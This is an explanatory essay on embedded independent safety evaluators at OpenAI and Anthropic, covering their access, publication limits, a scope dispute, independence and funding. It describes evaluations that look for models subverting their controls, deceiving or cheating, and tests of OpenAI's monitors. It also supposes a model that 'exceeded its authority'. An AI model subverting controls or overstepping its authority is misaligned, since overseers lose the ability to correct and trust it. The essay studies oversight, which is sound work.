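Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker than one of employee-like access, because a developer could keep it by giving an assessor only one week and a capped connection.

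On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and presented them as meeting its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce agrees that its own access falls short, describing it as "not comparable" to an employee's.

### What the four assessors agreed to do at OpenAI

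Apollo's agreement is the most ambitious. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people would work within OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. As quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo is to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
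3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo plans one public report on the first claim and another on the rest. The claims suit embedded work because an assessor with only a finished model could test the second claim but would struggle with the others. To check the third claim, for instance, Apollo needs records of what OpenAI's staff used the models for and what the monitors flagged.

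METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can sample checkpoints, read records of the run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on a test of OpenAI's monitors.

Transluce will study OpenAI's alignment tests, which are meant to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. It can run some tests of its own and has access to a few models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's staff, and to their unedited reasoning. It must ask OpenAI for any further access, but it will publish each request and whether OpenAI agreed. That record would let readers see whether a missing test was Transluce's choice.

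Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers but publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less assurance than an assessment with a public conclusion.

### What the assessors can publish

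Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced in October, is the best comparison. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

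| | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can keep out of the report | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture |
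| What the assessor can tell readers about it | How the redactions affect its conclusions | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | Whether it thinks the redactions were justified |

Transluce's terms weaken one of the main reasons for assessing models early, which is to let other developers learn from the results. If Transluce had found in August that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority, the board's committee would have received the result, but Transluce could not have published it because OpenAI never released the model.

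Apollo also cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If a researcher mentions that a monitor was off for a week in October, Apollo has to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but asking for confirmation also warns OpenAI of what Apollo has heard.

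Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, even if the employee contacted Apollo first. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help assessors find their blind spots, and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

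Google also took part, with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in METR's pilot exercise of February and March 2026, for which each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. The assessment window lasted a month, so it was closer to a long testing period than to a permanent presence.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing publicly. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Chen called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports both statements.

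Nightingale sided with Apollo and wrote that the access was not enough to assess the claims in its remit. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said that the original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

Chen's word "initial" leaves room for more access later, so OpenAI may still provide what Apollo expected. If Meinke is right, though, Apollo could at best say something about the first of its four claims, and only for one model. The constraint would be access, not time. Six people working 40 hours a week for four months supply about 4,000 hours, over six times what four people can do in 20 business days, but they can do little to check internal behaviour if they cannot see the records.

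The dispute also shows how a fixed term becomes a deadline. If Apollo spends three weeks of its four months negotiating, it loses 720 hours, more than a sixth of the total. OpenAI can wait while Apollo's term runs out. The agreement would protect Apollo better if the four months began only once the team had the promised access, and paused during disputes. Transluce's pilot is even shorter. Six weeks from Monday 7 December would contain 28 working days, excluding Christmas Day and New Year's Day, which is only eight more than the example in the EU Code.

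### Independence from the host

Assessors who work beside a developer's staff may come to share their assumptions. They also depend on the staff for information, and some may hope to work for the company later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. These rules don't prevent assessors from softening criticism of staff they have become friendly with.

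Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of stationing inspectors inside large banks. Unlike METR, which Anthropic invited, those inspectors have a legal right to be there. An assessor could reduce the risk of growing too close to the developer by rotating its staff and having someone who never worked on site review the conclusions. Frequent rotation would take a lot of staff time, because each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems.

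OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are sensible, but a developer could stretch them to exclude a persistent critic, so an assessor should publish how many people the developer rejected.

Funding is another difficulty. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That could greatly increase the number of assessors.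 But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it has reasons beyond the fee to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

### A conclusion is still due on some date

Embedded assessors still have to reach a conclusion before each release, but they can do much of the work beforehand. Suppose an assessment needs 400 hours. Of these, 240 go to designing tests, learning the developer's tools and trying the tests on early checkpoints, and 160 require the final version. The developer plans to finish training two and a half weeks before release, which gives a team of four exactly 400 hours. If training overruns and the release date stays put, the team completes:

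| Training overrun | Hours done if the team starts at the final version | Hours done if the team was already embedded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 |
| 1 week | 240 | 400 |
| 2 weeks | 80 | 320 |

The embedded team can absorb an overrun of a week and a half before it has to cut anything. This advantage shrinks if the final version behaves so differently that the team has to repeat earlier tests.

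Without a release deadline, an assessment can also continue indefinitely, because a team inside a developer can always read more transcripts or test a newer checkpoint. To prevent this, assessors could publish a dated conclusion every two months and add a short check of the final version before each release. The developer might then time its releases to follow a favourable conclusion, so assessors should be free to withdraw a conclusion as soon as new evidence contradicts it.
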